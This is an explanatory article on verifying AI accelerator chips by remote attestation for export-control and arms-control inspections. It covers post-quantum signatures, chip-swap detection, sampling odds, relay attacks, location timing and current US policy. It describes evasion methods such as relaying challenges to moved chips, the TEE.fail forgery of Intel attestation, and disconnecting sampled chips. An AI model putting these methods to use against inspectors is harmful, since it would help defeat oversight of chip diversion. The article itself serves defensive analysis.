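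An attestation checked before quantum computers could break elliptic-curve signatures would remain good evidence, because nobody could have forged it at the time. Owners of older chips might therefore be able to switch to a safer type of key. DICE derives keys from secrets that aren't elliptic-curve keys, and quantum computers are much less effective against hashes. New firmware could derive the new key from the same secret, and the chip could certify it with its old ECDSA key while ECDSA signatures could still be trusted. However, the chip's read-only code would still check firmware signatures with the old algorithm.

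Makers are dealing with this gradually through successive versions of Caliptra. According to the CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts the code, a fuse setting in version 1.1 determines whether the chip checks its firmware with ECDSA alone or with both ECDSA and LMS, a signature scheme built only from hashes. An LMS key can sign only a limited number of messages, and reusing any part of it can allow forgery. LMS therefore suits a maker that signs a few firmware releases a year, but not a chip that has to answer thousands of challenges and keep track of which parts of the key it has used, even through a power cut.

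Version 2.0 adds ML-DSA, a signature scheme that the US standards institute NIST adopted in 2024. Leaving out some compression, the public key is a matrix *A* and a vector

*t* = *A*·*s*₁ + *s*₂

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are secret and all their coefficients are small. Without *s*₂, anyone could solve for *s*₁ by ordinary elimination. With it, nobody knows a practical method, even on a quantum computer. To sign, the chip picks a random *y*, hashes the message together with the leading digits of *A*·*y* to get a number *c*, and publishes *c* and

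*z* = *y* + *c*·*s*₁

The signer starts again with a new *y* if *z* would reveal something about *s*₁. The verifier calculates *A*·*z* − *c*·*t*, which equals *A*·*y* − *c*·*s*₂. Because *s*₂ is small, the leading digits of the result match those of *A*·*y*, with a short hint in the signature to resolve borderline cases. For the signature to be valid, hashing these digits with the message must give *c* again.

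Caliptra uses ML-DSA-87, the strongest version, in which *A* has eight rows and seven columns. An ML-DSA-87 public key takes 2,592 bytes and a signature takes 4,627, compared with 96 bytes each for ECDSA P-384. In a chain of six certificates, switching from ECDSA P-384 to ML-DSA-87 would increase the total size of the keys and signatures from about 1.2 kilobytes to more than 43 kilobytes, which matters for a small controller on a slow management bus.

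The message format also has to change. NVIDIA's guide lists SPDM 1.1 for the NVLink 6 switch chip, the ConnectX-9 and related devices. SPDM 1.1 predates the ML-DSA standard, so a chip limited to it has no standard way to provide an ML-DSA signature.

Caliptra 2.0 puts both an ECDSA and an ML-DSA signature on its certificates. ML-DSA is new, and someone may still find a flaw in it that an ordinary computer can exploit. A forger would have to break both schemes if the verifier requires both signatures, but only the weaker scheme if the verifier accepts either one.

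The new signatures don't protect the data itself. The H100 and its driver agree on session keys through an elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman exchange, which a quantum computer could also break. Someone who records the encrypted traffic between a processor and a GPU today could decrypt it once such a computer exists, whatever algorithm signed the exchange. Preventing this requires replacing the key exchange too.

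## Replacing a chip with a fake or with another genuine one

A stronger signature scheme doesn't help if the verifier accepts an answer from the wrong chip. Suppose a data centre's owner declares 10,000 H100s to an inspector, each in a numbered slot, and the inspector wants to check whether the owner has replaced any. Assume for now that the owner can't copy a private key out of a chip or pass a challenge to a genuine chip elsewhere. The table shows what remote attestation reveals in five situations.

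| What the owner did | Certificates and signature | Public key compared with the one on record |
|---|---|---|
| Installed a part with no valid key | Fail, or no answer | No match |
| Installed another genuine H100 | Pass | No match |
| Installed a genuine GPU of another model | Pass, but the result lists another model | No match |
| Moved the original silicon to another board | Pass | Match |
| Added undeclared chips elsewhere | Pass for the declared chips | Match for the declared chips |

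### A part with no valid key

A program that imitates an H100 can make up its own certificates, which don't lead back to NVIDIA's root, or copy a real chip's certificates, in which case it can't sign the report. Either way the verifier rejects its answer, whereas a non-working replica sends no answer.

The alleged smuggling scheme in the New York indictment used replica servers that didn't work. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants staged them for an audit by the server manufacturer in August 2025 and later reused some for the Commerce Department's inspection. The replicas couldn't have signed a nonce, but the servers were supposedly in storage, and genuine servers can't sign one while boxed and switched off either. Attestation would have exposed the replicas only if the inspectors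 had unpacked some and tried to switch them on. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to probe equipment physically to confirm that it works.

### A genuine chip in the wrong slot

If the owner puts a different genuine H100 in slot 417, every check in NVIDIA's software can pass. Nertney writes that checking the device certificate against NVIDIA's authority verifies that NVIDIA manufactured the device, which is also true of the replacement. None of NVIDIA's documented findings covers whether the GPU's identifier matches an expected value. Only the inspector knows which chip belongs in slot 417, so the inspector has to make that comparison.

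An inspector has reason to care which H100 is installed, because an owner could sell declared chips to a smuggler and fill the empty slots from an undeclared stock. An owner could also remove a chip that holds evidence the inspector wants to examine. A cloud customer usually has no reason to care which H100 does the work, as long as it is genuine and correctly configured.

Even without a record of which chip belongs in which slot, the inspector can reject a public key that has already appeared for another slot. This check stops one genuine chip from answering for a hundred slots, but it doesn't detect a hundred different genuine replacements.

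A genuine GPU of a different model can also pass attestation. NVIDIA's attestation result lists the hardware model as text, which the customer has to compare with the model on the invoice. The result also includes a check of the GPU's architecture, but the documented condition is only that the GPU belongs to the Ampere or Hopper generation. An H200, a later Hopper product, would meet that condition if it replaced an H100.

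NVIDIA describes the model field only as "GPU Hardware Model" and doesn't explain how specifically it identifies a product. Nertney lists several products that use the H100, including HGX and DGX systems and a PCIe card. If the field identifies the silicon and not the product, an owner could exchange one of these products for another without changing the field's value, though the public key would still be different.

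### Recording the expected key for each slot

To detect a swap between genuine chips, the inspector needs an earlier list of which key belongs to which slot. When the data centre installs the GPUs, someone the inspector trusts has the chip in each slot answer a fresh challenge and records its public key beside the slot number. In later checks, the inspector verifies each chip's answer and compares its key with the list. If the key is listed under another slot, somebody has moved the chip, and if it isn't on the list, the chip was installed after the list was made.

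The list should contain device identity keys rather than attestation keys. If Gu and colleagues are right about how the H100 makes its attestation key, that key changes with the measured firmware, so a list of attestation keys could produce 10,000 false alarms after one update. At 96 bytes each, 10,000 identity keys fit in a megabyte.

If the owner swapped a chip before the inspector's visit, the inspector lists the replacement as the expected chip. A supplier could reduce this risk by sending the chips' identifiers with the order, since NVIDIA's identity service can look up a certificate from a chip's identifier.

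US export records are a poor substitute for such a list. Avellar and Grunewald explain that licence applications and export filings show cumulative shipments, not what is at a site now, and that the general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. However, data centres with Data Center Validated End User status must keep logs and report twice a year. Rough information can still be useful. If a building is too small to hold the number of chips its owner claims, the inspector doesn't need serial numbers to suspect a violation.

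The Open Compute Project describes an alternative to the list, in which a data-centre operator issues its own identity certificate for each device it holds. A verifier that trusts only the operator's root rejects a genuine chip that the operator never certified. This suits a company guarding against thieves or a dishonest contractor, but an inspector who suspects the operator would need to issue the certificates instead.

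A remote check also cannot confirm which slot a chip is in, because the owner's network determines which chip receives a challenge addressed to, say, slot 417. The right key shows that the recorded chip still works and can be reached, but somebody has to inspect the slot in person to confirm that the chip is there. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests that chips could verify one another's identities directly, which might tie a chip to its neighbours instead of to a number that the owner assigns. The same survey lists hard-to-spoof chip identifiers as an unsolved problem, with open questions about their security and their effect on performance.

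Honest owners also replace chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, where staff physically replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would replace 45 a year, and the owner would have to report each new key. A dead chip can't sign, so attestation can't confirm that the part handed in as broken is the one on the list. An owner could sell the working chip and hand in scrap with a copied serial number. An owner who did this with 100 chips in a year would report more than three times the expected number of replacements, which an inspector should notice, but a handful would be hard to tell from genuine failures.

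### Challenging a random sample

An inspector could challenge all 10,000 chips, but confirming their slots takes staff time. The checks may also interrupt work, since switching an H100 into or out of confidential mode requires a reset, according to Nertney. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends short-notice, randomly timed inspections that rely heavily on random samples where sampling gives a high probability of detecting violations. For example, inspectors looking for tampering could choose chips by their unique identifiers and have the operator provide access to them.

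Suppose the owner has swapped 100 of the 10,000 chips and the inspector challenges 300. The first choice misses the swapped chips with probability 9,900/10,000. If it does, the second misses them with probability 9,899/9,999, and so on. With *N* chips, *m* of them swapped, and *n* challenges, where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*, multiplying these fractions gives

P(at least one found) = 1 − C(*N* − *m*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*n*

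The exact formula gives 95.3%. The approximation, 1 − 0.99^300, gives 95.1%.

The result depends heavily on how many chips the owner swapped.

| Chips swapped out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 challenges find at least one | Challenges needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |
| 10 | 26% | about 2,590 |
| 100 | 95% | 294 |
| 500 | over 99.99% | 59 |

The size of the fleet matters much less than the share of chips swapped. If the owner of a million chips had swapped 1% of them, about 300 challenges would again be enough. Sampling is therefore likely to catch large-scale diversion but can easily miss the theft of a few chips. Repeated sampling helps if the swapped chips stay in place. With ten swapped chips in a fleet of 10,000 and a new random sample of 300 every month, the chance of finding at least one within a year is about 97%.

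The formula rests on several assumptions:

- The inspector picks the sample at random, and the owner can't predict it. If the owner knows a day ahead which slots will come up, the owner can arrange for the right chips to be there.
- The inspector has the correct key for each sampled slot. With only a certificate check, the chance of detecting genuine replacements is zero, however large the sample.
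- The owner can't return the original chip to its slot between the challenge and the deadline.
- A swapped chip always fails the check, which means that no key has leaked and no challenge has been passed on to the original chip.
- A missing answer counts as a problem until someone explains it.

If the owner had swapped 100 or more chips, the inspector would probably have found one, but a clean sample doesn't rule out a smaller number of swaps.

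### What the key is attached to

The H100's identity key is in the GPU die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. The key stays with the chip, so the public key still matches the list when the chip moves to another server or country.

Moving the bare die to a new package would be much harder, because the die shares its package with the H100's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). If somebody managed it, the verifier would probably still see the expected key. The new board might hold a different version of the VBIOS, which the report would list, but the measurements would match NVIDIA's reference file for that version. If the card's EEPROM holds the chip's public key, as Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud say, the owner would have to copy that too, which is easy because the public key isn't secret.

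Nothing ties the key to the memory, the board, the server's case or a seal. Disabling a faulty memory channel changes the H100's measurements, but no measurement that NVIDIA's engineers have described identifies an individual memory part. On a GB200 switch tray, NVIDIA keeps the key used to attest an NVSwitch chip in an external root of trust, not on the chip.

Passing the check therefore doesn't show that the package is unopened. NVIDIA documents no measurement of a lid or a seal. If someone cut the package open, attached probes and closed it again without breaking the chip, the chip would sign as before. The H100 doesn't encrypt its HBM, so an attacker would have good reason to try this. Nertney writes that NVIDIA considers this memory secure against common physical attack tools. Gu and colleagues exclude from their threat model attacks that open the package to probe its connections or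 memory, describing them as technically difficult and likely to damage the silicon permanently. The risk of damage is a practical deterrent to someone with one chip, but an owner with thousands can afford to ruin some.

Inspectors have to examine a chip to know whether anyone has opened it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) assumes that an owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its attestation, but argues that inspection can still catch the owner because most hardware attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide, especially if it has tamper-evident packaging. The inspector would go to the chip or have it brought to a neutral site, and first check that its serial number matches the one requested. Checking the chip's key during the same inspection would be sensible.

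A signature could be evidence that an enclosure hasn't been opened if opening it destroyed the key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes one such proposal, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG). A tamper-proof enclosure would surround the accelerator and a secure processor, and an attempt to extract the private key could, for example, make the chip destroy itself. The paper estimates that development would take one or two years, and that mass-producing the mechanism and retrofitting existing chips would take another year.

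### Extra chips beside the declared ones

If the owner leaves all 10,000 declared chips in place and untouched but runs 2,000 undeclared chips in the next building, the recorded chips will still answer every challenge correctly.

According to NVIDIA's *Architecture*, the company's verifier for servers with several GPUs counts the GPUs and NVSwitch chips in the system, attests each one, and then checks that they are connected in the expected configuration. The sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* covers eight GPUs and four switches. These checks could expose a missing GPU or a wrong connection, but the count comes from the machine under test and covers only that machine, so it would miss an undeclared second server, which would not run the tool.

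A puzzle that takes a lot of computing power doesn't help either. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* suggests using one that only a large group of chips in one place could solve in time, to show that an owner hasn't sold or dispersed them. Solving it would show that at least a certain number of chips are there, but undeclared chips would only make it easier to solve.

Finding undeclared chips therefore depends on other evidence. For chips already in circulation, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests combining self-reporting, intelligence operations and whistleblowers, but says this is likely to be less reliable than controls on new production. Once someone finds a working chip, its identity key identifies it even if the owner has removed the labels, and an inspector with a complete register can establish that nobody declared it.

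### Chips that can't answer

Many accelerators can't take part in these checks. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation*, the GPU must be an H100 or later, in a version that supports confidential computing, and assigned to a confidential virtual machine. An owner whose H100s train models in the ordinary mode would have to reconfigure the sampled machines first. An inspector also can't add older GPUs by updating a list of keys.

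*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) proposes a test that customers can run on rented GPUs that lack attestation. A program measures how long each processing block takes to reach different regions of memory. The customer saves this map of timings and compares it with later ones to see whether the provider has substituted another GPU. On an RTX 5090 running at full load for six hours, the timings typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles.

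The test also helps identify a GPU's model. A V100's memory showed no divisions, while an H200's and a B200's each split into two halves, with a delay of about 30 cycles for crossing between them. The evidence that the test can identify an individual GPU is weaker. Alpay and Alpay distinguished an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000 without error, but these are different models with 170 and 188 processing blocks. They rely on earlier research for the claim that two GPUs of the same model differ measurably. Because a timing map isn't a secret key, a provider that saved one could, in principle, intercept the program and return the saved numbers from another GPU.

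Chips that can normally attest may also fail to answer because they are broken, switched off, in a warehouse or on a ship. A network or service fault can also prevent an answer. Intel warns that its attestation service returns no token if NVIDIA's service is unavailable, and that the nonce may expire during a long delay. The owner may also have disconnected the chip on purpose, and Nertney says the H100's protections don't cover denial-of-service attacks. An inspector can't distinguish these causes remotely.

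The inspector and the owner therefore have to agree in advance on how to treat missing answers. If the inspector excuses them, the owner can disconnect the 100 swapped chips, and the inspector will find nothing wrong in the sample of 300. If the inspector treats every missing answer as cheating, an honest owner will be accused whenever a GPU fails.

Under the random return requests that Avellar and Grunewald propose, a missing or late chip would trigger further investigation or an on-site inspection but wouldn't count as proof of a violation. A similar rule for attestation could require the owner to list all out-of-service chips before the inspector draws the sample, so that the owner can't declare a chip broken after the inspector has picked it. An unlisted chip that didn't answer would get a second challenge with a fixed deadline. If it missed that too, the owner would have to show it to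 an inspector.

Hardware failures are probably rare enough for such a rule to work. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year, three or four of the 10,000 chips would be out of service at any time if each replacement took four weeks. A sample of 300 would include one of them about one time in ten. If the owner had disconnected 100 swapped chips, the same sample would include three on average. The replacement rate comes from one site and leaves out reboots and maintenance, and shutting down a server can stop eight GPUs from responding at once. Even so, an inspector would usually have only a few slots to visit after each sample.

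## Answering from a genuine chip somewhere else

An owner who has swapped out a chip can still pass the check without stealing any key, contrary to what the sampling calculation assumed. When the inspector challenges slot 417, a small program there can send the nonce over the internet to the original chip, wherever it now is, and return the signed report as if the chip were still in the slot. In this attack, called a relay, the public key matches the inspector's record because the recorded chip signed the report.

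### Why a fresh and valid signature isn't enough

A matching nonce proves that the chip signed after the challenge went out, but not where the chip was, and the signed data doesn't depend on the route the messages took. Adding a signed location field would help only if the chip could reliably determine its location, which a GPU in a server rack can't do.

Relays have two main uses. A smuggler wants an inspector to believe that a chip is still at its declared site, so the declared chip answers from another country. A dishonest cloud operator wants a customer to believe that a protected GPU is handling the customer's data, so a genuine GPU answers while an unprotected machine does the work. One protected GPU can answer for many such machines, unless somebody notices the same key appearing repeatedly. A defence against one of these relays may not stop the other.

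### TEE.fail

Chuang, Seto and colleagues demonstrated the cloud operator's relay on real products in *TEE.fail*, attacking the processors that protect confidential virtual machines. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the general term for such protected zones.) They announced the work in October 2025 and summarised it in a poster for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system. The equipment, which attaches to the server's memory, cost under $1,000 second-hand. Earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. The attack targeted servers with fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. According to The Hacker News (2025), two similar attacks published a few weeks earlier had worked only on older DDR4 memory.

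The researchers recovered the Provisioning Certification Key from an Intel machine. This key has much the same role in an Intel processor as the device identity key has in an H100. Intel certifies it, and it certifies the key that signs attestation reports. The machine had "UpToDate" status, meaning Intel's check found no missing updates, so a verifier had no warning. With the key, the researchers could forge a report that any software they chose was running under Intel's protection.

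The researchers then tested dstack, Phala Network's software kit for running applications in Intel confidential virtual machines. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer "as if it were our own", and the check accepted it. Two applications built on dstack, one for hosting programming notebooks and one a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while their workloads ran unprotected.

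The researchers neither extracted nor needed a GPU key. The keys they report taking all came from the processor side. NVIDIA's part of the check passed because the evidence was true of the GPU that had signed it. Normally, the approved software in the virtual machine ensures that the evidence comes from the GPU the customer is using, but the forged Intel report indicated that this software was present when it wasn't.

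The weakness comes from these processors always encrypting the same data at the same address to the same result, so someone who can watch the memory traffic can learn from repetitions. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says it can't change this on existing processors through a microcode update, and they expect this type of attack to stay possible for the foreseeable future.

Both processor makers replied on 28 October 2025. Intel confirms in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the work covers its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6, and maintains its earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for its confidential virtual machines too.

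These replies match what the two companies had promised. The companies' protections are meant for a customer who trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings but doesn't trust all of its administrators or host software. Chuang and colleagues object that many blockchain projects use the same processors to avoid trusting the operator at all, and let anyone who passes attestation join. An arms-control or export-control inspector can't trust the operator either.

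### Tying the GPU's report to the processor's

Checking the processor and the GPU together helps against operators who don't hold a stolen Intel key, which is most of them. Intel's Trust Authority collects evidence from the two separately and embeds NVIDIA's signed verdict on the GPU in its own token.

The combined token doesn't prove that the processor and the GPU are in the same machine. Intel's documentation even allows the GPU to be in a remote server, provided that the GPU's driver runs on that server too. The two are linked through software, because the processor's report shows which driver and attestation client the virtual machine loaded. If both are the approved versions, they passed on the evidence of the GPU they were communicating with. An operator who wanted to insert another GPU's report would have to alter the driver or the client, which would change the measurements.

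The virtual machine can make the connection harder to tamper with later. Intel's report has a 64-byte field that the virtual machine can fill with any data. The virtual machine could use 32 bytes for a hash of the GPU's report and the other 32 for the verifier's nonce. Nobody could then pair that processor report with a different GPU's evidence. But software in the virtual machine still chooses which GPU report to hash, so this adds no protection if the processor report is forged.

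A customer who relies on this defence has to trust the processor maker's keys and the server's physical security, and trust that the list of approved software includes the GPU driver. TEE.fail defeated this defence by compromising the keys.

### Doing the work inside the authenticated session

The H100 signs the key exchange that opens its encrypted session, so someone relaying the session to another building can delay or drop messages but can't read or change them. If the customer's data and programs travel only through that session, the GPU that signed the key exchange also does the work.

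The customer's software has to compare the device certificates to check that the attestation report and the session belong to the same chip. If it fetches a report through one channel and sends the work through another, the operator can connect the two channels to different GPUs.

The customer still depends on the processor, because a fake virtual machine would hold the session keys. The same problem arises on the customer's own connection to the virtual machine. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes two attacks on protocols that attach attestation to TLS, the standard encryption for web connections. In one, an attacker steers the customer to a second virtual machine with identical measurements on another server. In the other, an attacker opens a session with a genuine virtual machine and reuses that session's details in a separate session with the customer, which lets the attacker read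 both.

Protocols that put only a nonce in the report are weak against the second attack. Stronger protocols include the virtual machine's certificate, so the attacker would also need the matching private key. Sakurai argues that if the software is sound, an attacker could get that key only through a physical attack.

A session doesn't help an inspector who is looking for smuggled chips, because it works equally well from any country.

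### Accepting only machines known to be at secure sites

Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers accept only individual processors known to be in physically secure places. Several blockchain projects are adopting lists of such processors. Each Intel processor has its own identifier, which appears in the certificate used to verify its reports.

Sakurai explains that a list can work even after somebody has extracted a key, because Intel's certificate ties each key to the processor it came from. An attacker who takes a key from a server in a garage can forge reports, but they will carry the identifier of that server's processor, which isn't on the list. To impersonate a listed processor, the attacker would need physical access to it. The inspector's record of H100 identity keys gives the same protection for GPUs.

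The user of a list has to trust whoever compiled it, the guards at the site, and the process for removing machines from the list when they leave. The user also has to assume that nobody extracted a key from a machine before it arrived. Sakurai suggests that organisations reset a processor's attestation data when they install the processor, which Intel's SGX Factory Reset allows.

Sakurai also describes the Proof of Cloud Alliance, which maintains a shared registry matching processor identifiers to physical locations. Several independent organisations run the registry. They can add entries by majority vote but can't rewrite old ones. To support an entry, the members may send someone to witness the machine in person or attach a tamper-evident radio tag. This spreads trust over several parties but requires more work for each machine.

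A list suits a customer who wants to keep strangers' machines out. It's weaker against an owner who moves a listed machine, because the machine keeps the same identifier and its list entry stays wrong until someone notices the move.

### Sites and organisations that endorse their machines

A verifier can ask for a signed statement from the organisation that runs the machine instead of relying on a list. The simplest version is Sakurai's TEE Anchor. The organisation reads the processor's identifier from the maker's evidence and puts it in a certificate signed under its own root key. A verifier does the ordinary attestation check, then confirms that the identifier in the report matches the one in the certificate. A report relayed from another machine has a different identifier and fails. When the organisation sells or retires a machine, it revokes the certificate without waiting for the processor's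 maker to act.

Sakurai's prototype covers Intel, AMD and Arm processors, although the Arm tests used an emulator because no production hardware existed. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

AMD and Intel have related schemes. AMD can give a cloud provider a signing key that replaces the chip's own, so each report shows which provider's fleet it came from. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements let an owner sign a statement about a machine's identifier, much as TEE Anchor does, but Intel designed them for its own processors.

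*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate design that uses a TPM as a second source of evidence. It is meant to let a customer confirm that a confidential virtual machine runs in a particular cloud company's data centre. (The Alliance has a similar name but is a different project.) The cloud company certifies the TPMs in its own servers, and the design links the processor's report to one of those TPMs.

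The difficult case is a rented server on which the tenant controls all the software below the virtual machine. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the tenant may run the virtual machine on hardware at home and forward every TPM request to an honest server in the cloud, which they call a mix-and-match attack. In their defence, the physical TPM records hashes of the host's start-up software. A software TPM on the host gets a signing key that it can use only if those hashes are right. The virtual machine then puts a hash of that key's public half into its Intel report. A verifier can trace the Intel report to the software TPM, then to the physical TPM, and finally to the cloud company's certificate.

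The design was built on Google Cloud servers with Intel processors and has a formal security proof. The proof assumes that nobody can forge the processor's signature, but TEE.fail made such forgery possible. Going by the stated assumptions, someone with an extracted Intel key could apparently rent one server from the cloud company and forge an Intel report that names that server's TPM key. The forgery would fail if the verifier also checked that the processor belonged to the cloud company, so the design also seems to need a list or a certificate like TEE Anchor's.

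Sakurai adds that a TPM brings its own weaknesses, including a published attack on TPM keys that needs no physical access.

All of these schemes depend on trusting the endorsing organisation. Rezabek and colleagues explicitly assume that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation than it could gain by attacking its own servers. That's reasonable for a bank choosing among large providers. An inspector who suspects the operator would need an endorsement from somebody else, such as the data centre's landlord.

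None of these schemes covers GPUs yet. An organisation could endorse its H100s in the same way, but the endorsement would show only who claims the GPU. A verifier would still have to trust the claimant about where the GPU is.

### What a stopwatch can add

The defences so far depend on a person or organisation to vouch for the location. Physics sets a limit that doesn't. Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum and about two-thirds of that, 200 km, in glass fibre. A challenge has to reach the chip and the answer has to come back, so each millisecond of round trip allows at most 100 km of distance. If the verifier measures a round trip of *T* milliseconds, and the chip needs at least *p* milliseconds to produce its answer, then

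distance ≤ 100 km × (*T* − *p*)

A relay can't reply faster than this limit allows, because the messages still have to travel to the real chip and back. An owner can make the reply slower but not faster, so a quick reply is good evidence that the chip is near. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, since the network may have been busy.

The difficulty is *p*. Suppose an H100 takes between 5 and 8 milliseconds to sign, depending on what else it is doing (the numbers are invented). The declared site is 20 km from the verifier's server, so the journey takes 0.2 milliseconds there and back. To avoid accusing honest owners, the verifier has to allow 8.2 milliseconds. A relayed chip that signs in 5 milliseconds has 3.2 milliseconds left for travel and could be 320 km away. Any unexplained time in the reply becomes distance:

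| Unexplained time | Distance it allows |
|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | 10 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km |
| 100 ms | 10,000 km |
| 200 ms or more | Anywhere on Earth |

Repeated challenges help with random variation in reply times. If the verifier sends a hundred and keeps the fastest reply, an honest chip will probably have signed at nearly its best speed at least once, so the verifier only has to allow for that speed. Repetition can't remove uncertainty about the best speed itself. If the owner can make a relayed chip sign 2 milliseconds faster than the verifier thinks possible, for instance by running it at a higher clock rate, the chip can be up to 200 km farther away than the verifier calculates.

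There seems to be no published measurement of how long an H100 takes to answer an attestation request. The nearest figures are for TPMs. Sakurai cites Rezabek and colleagues as reporting about 550 milliseconds for a signed report from a physical TPM and about 300 from a virtual one. Even 300 milliseconds is long enough for a signal to reach any point on Earth and return, but the variation in signing time matters more than the average. If a device's signing time were always within 2% of 550 milliseconds, a relay could hide a delay of up to 22 milliseconds, enough to reach a chip 2,200 km away and return. A GPU's security processor may be much faster and steadier than a TPM, but somebody has to measure it before timing can support an inspection.

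A different protocol could avoid timing the signature. The verifier and the chip would first agree on a shared secret in an authenticated session. In the timed part, the verifier would send a random number and the chip would return an HMAC of it under that secret, which takes far less time than producing a full attestation report. The chip could sign a record of the exchange afterwards. The firmware would have to give the timed reply a short, steady path out of the chip. It would also have to keep the secret from the host, because otherwise the owner could place a copy near the verifier. NVIDIA's documented attestation does not include such a protocol.

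The network part of the measurement is already quite precise. Alpay and Alpay used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measurement devices at known locations, to locate rented GPU servers. For a server with a B200, the nearest device recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which puts the server within 79 km of it. Adding measurements from 167 other devices placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. They discarded the result from one further device because its time was impossibly short for its registered position, which was wrong. For a V100 in a region with fewer devices, the margin was 270 km. In an earlier test, the rented machine timed distant servers instead. The tightest limit on location was a circle with a radius of 3,168 km, and the method couldn't rule out Reykjavik for a machine in Sofia.

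These limits assume that data travels at fibre speed. A determined owner could send signals part of the way by microwave, which travels through air at nearly the speed of light. The strict limit is therefore 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time, which widens the 79 km circle to about 119 km.

A larger problem is that the server's network connection answered these measurements, not the GPU, so the 44 km applies to the server. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that network timing alone is vulnerable to relays and propose to fix this by adding their map of the GPU's internal timings, which a proxy with a different GPU couldn't reproduce. But the two tests are run separately and only combined in one file, so a proxy near the claimed site could answer the network test while the enrolled GPU ran the other test somewhere else. To locate the GPU, the verifier has to time a reply that only the GPU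 could have made.

### NVIDIA's location software

In December 2025, NVIDIA introduced an optional service for monitoring the health of data-centre GPUs that can also estimate their location. PC Guide, citing Reuters, reported that it does this by measuring the delay between the GPU and NVIDIA's servers, and that it is about as accurate as looking up an internet address. That is often enough to identify a country, but much less precise than the best results above.

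NVIDIA now calls the service Fleet Intelligence. A program on the customer's server sends data about the GPUs to NVIDIA's cloud, and Fleet Intelligence checks the GPUs' integrity using the same remote attestation service and reference files that confidential-computing customers use. Public descriptions don't make clear whether NVIDIA times the signed answer or only the program's ordinary network traffic. If NVIDIA times only the traffic, an owner could run the program at the declared site and relay the attestation requests to a chip abroad.

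NVIDIA has made the service compulsory for more customers as pressure over smuggling has grown. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that Southeast Asian cloud companies had to enrol to become official NVIDIA partners. Enrolment was otherwise voluntary, and NVIDIA didn't automatically receive location data from every user.

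On 30 November, NVIDIA announced a wider expansion of its export-control programmes. According to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, all neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States must now use the service. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that NVIDIA will use it to verify the identity and location of hardware during inspections by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, and will also make physical checks after delivery. NVIDIA hasn't disclosed any penalties for non-compliance.

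The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs, while *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites one estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Chips that smugglers already have are unlikely to be enrolled. The service is more likely to detect an enrolled chip that stops reporting or starts reporting with a longer delay, and the physical checks can then establish what happened to it.

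### The Chip Security Act

US law may soon require checks on exported chips, though not necessarily cryptographic ones. Members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version 42–0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department a year after the act becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to enable reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chips. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the text's examples include periodic on-site audits. The requirement would apply only as far as practicable, using techniques that are feasible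 on the day the act takes effect.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) sums up the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location estimates based on a ping. "Attestations" presumably means statements by a company, not signed reports from chips. The Commerce Department could therefore satisfy the act without timing any replies. A relay can't deceive an inspector at the rack, but Rehman objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random, which would give an owner time to put the missing chips back.

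Industry and lawmakers have disagreed about whether the ping is feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, but not in writing, that the company could implement the requirements. NVIDIA didn't respond to requests for comment. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary supporting the bill, reports that delay-based location checks have already been demonstrated on H100s, but a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't test resistance to relays.

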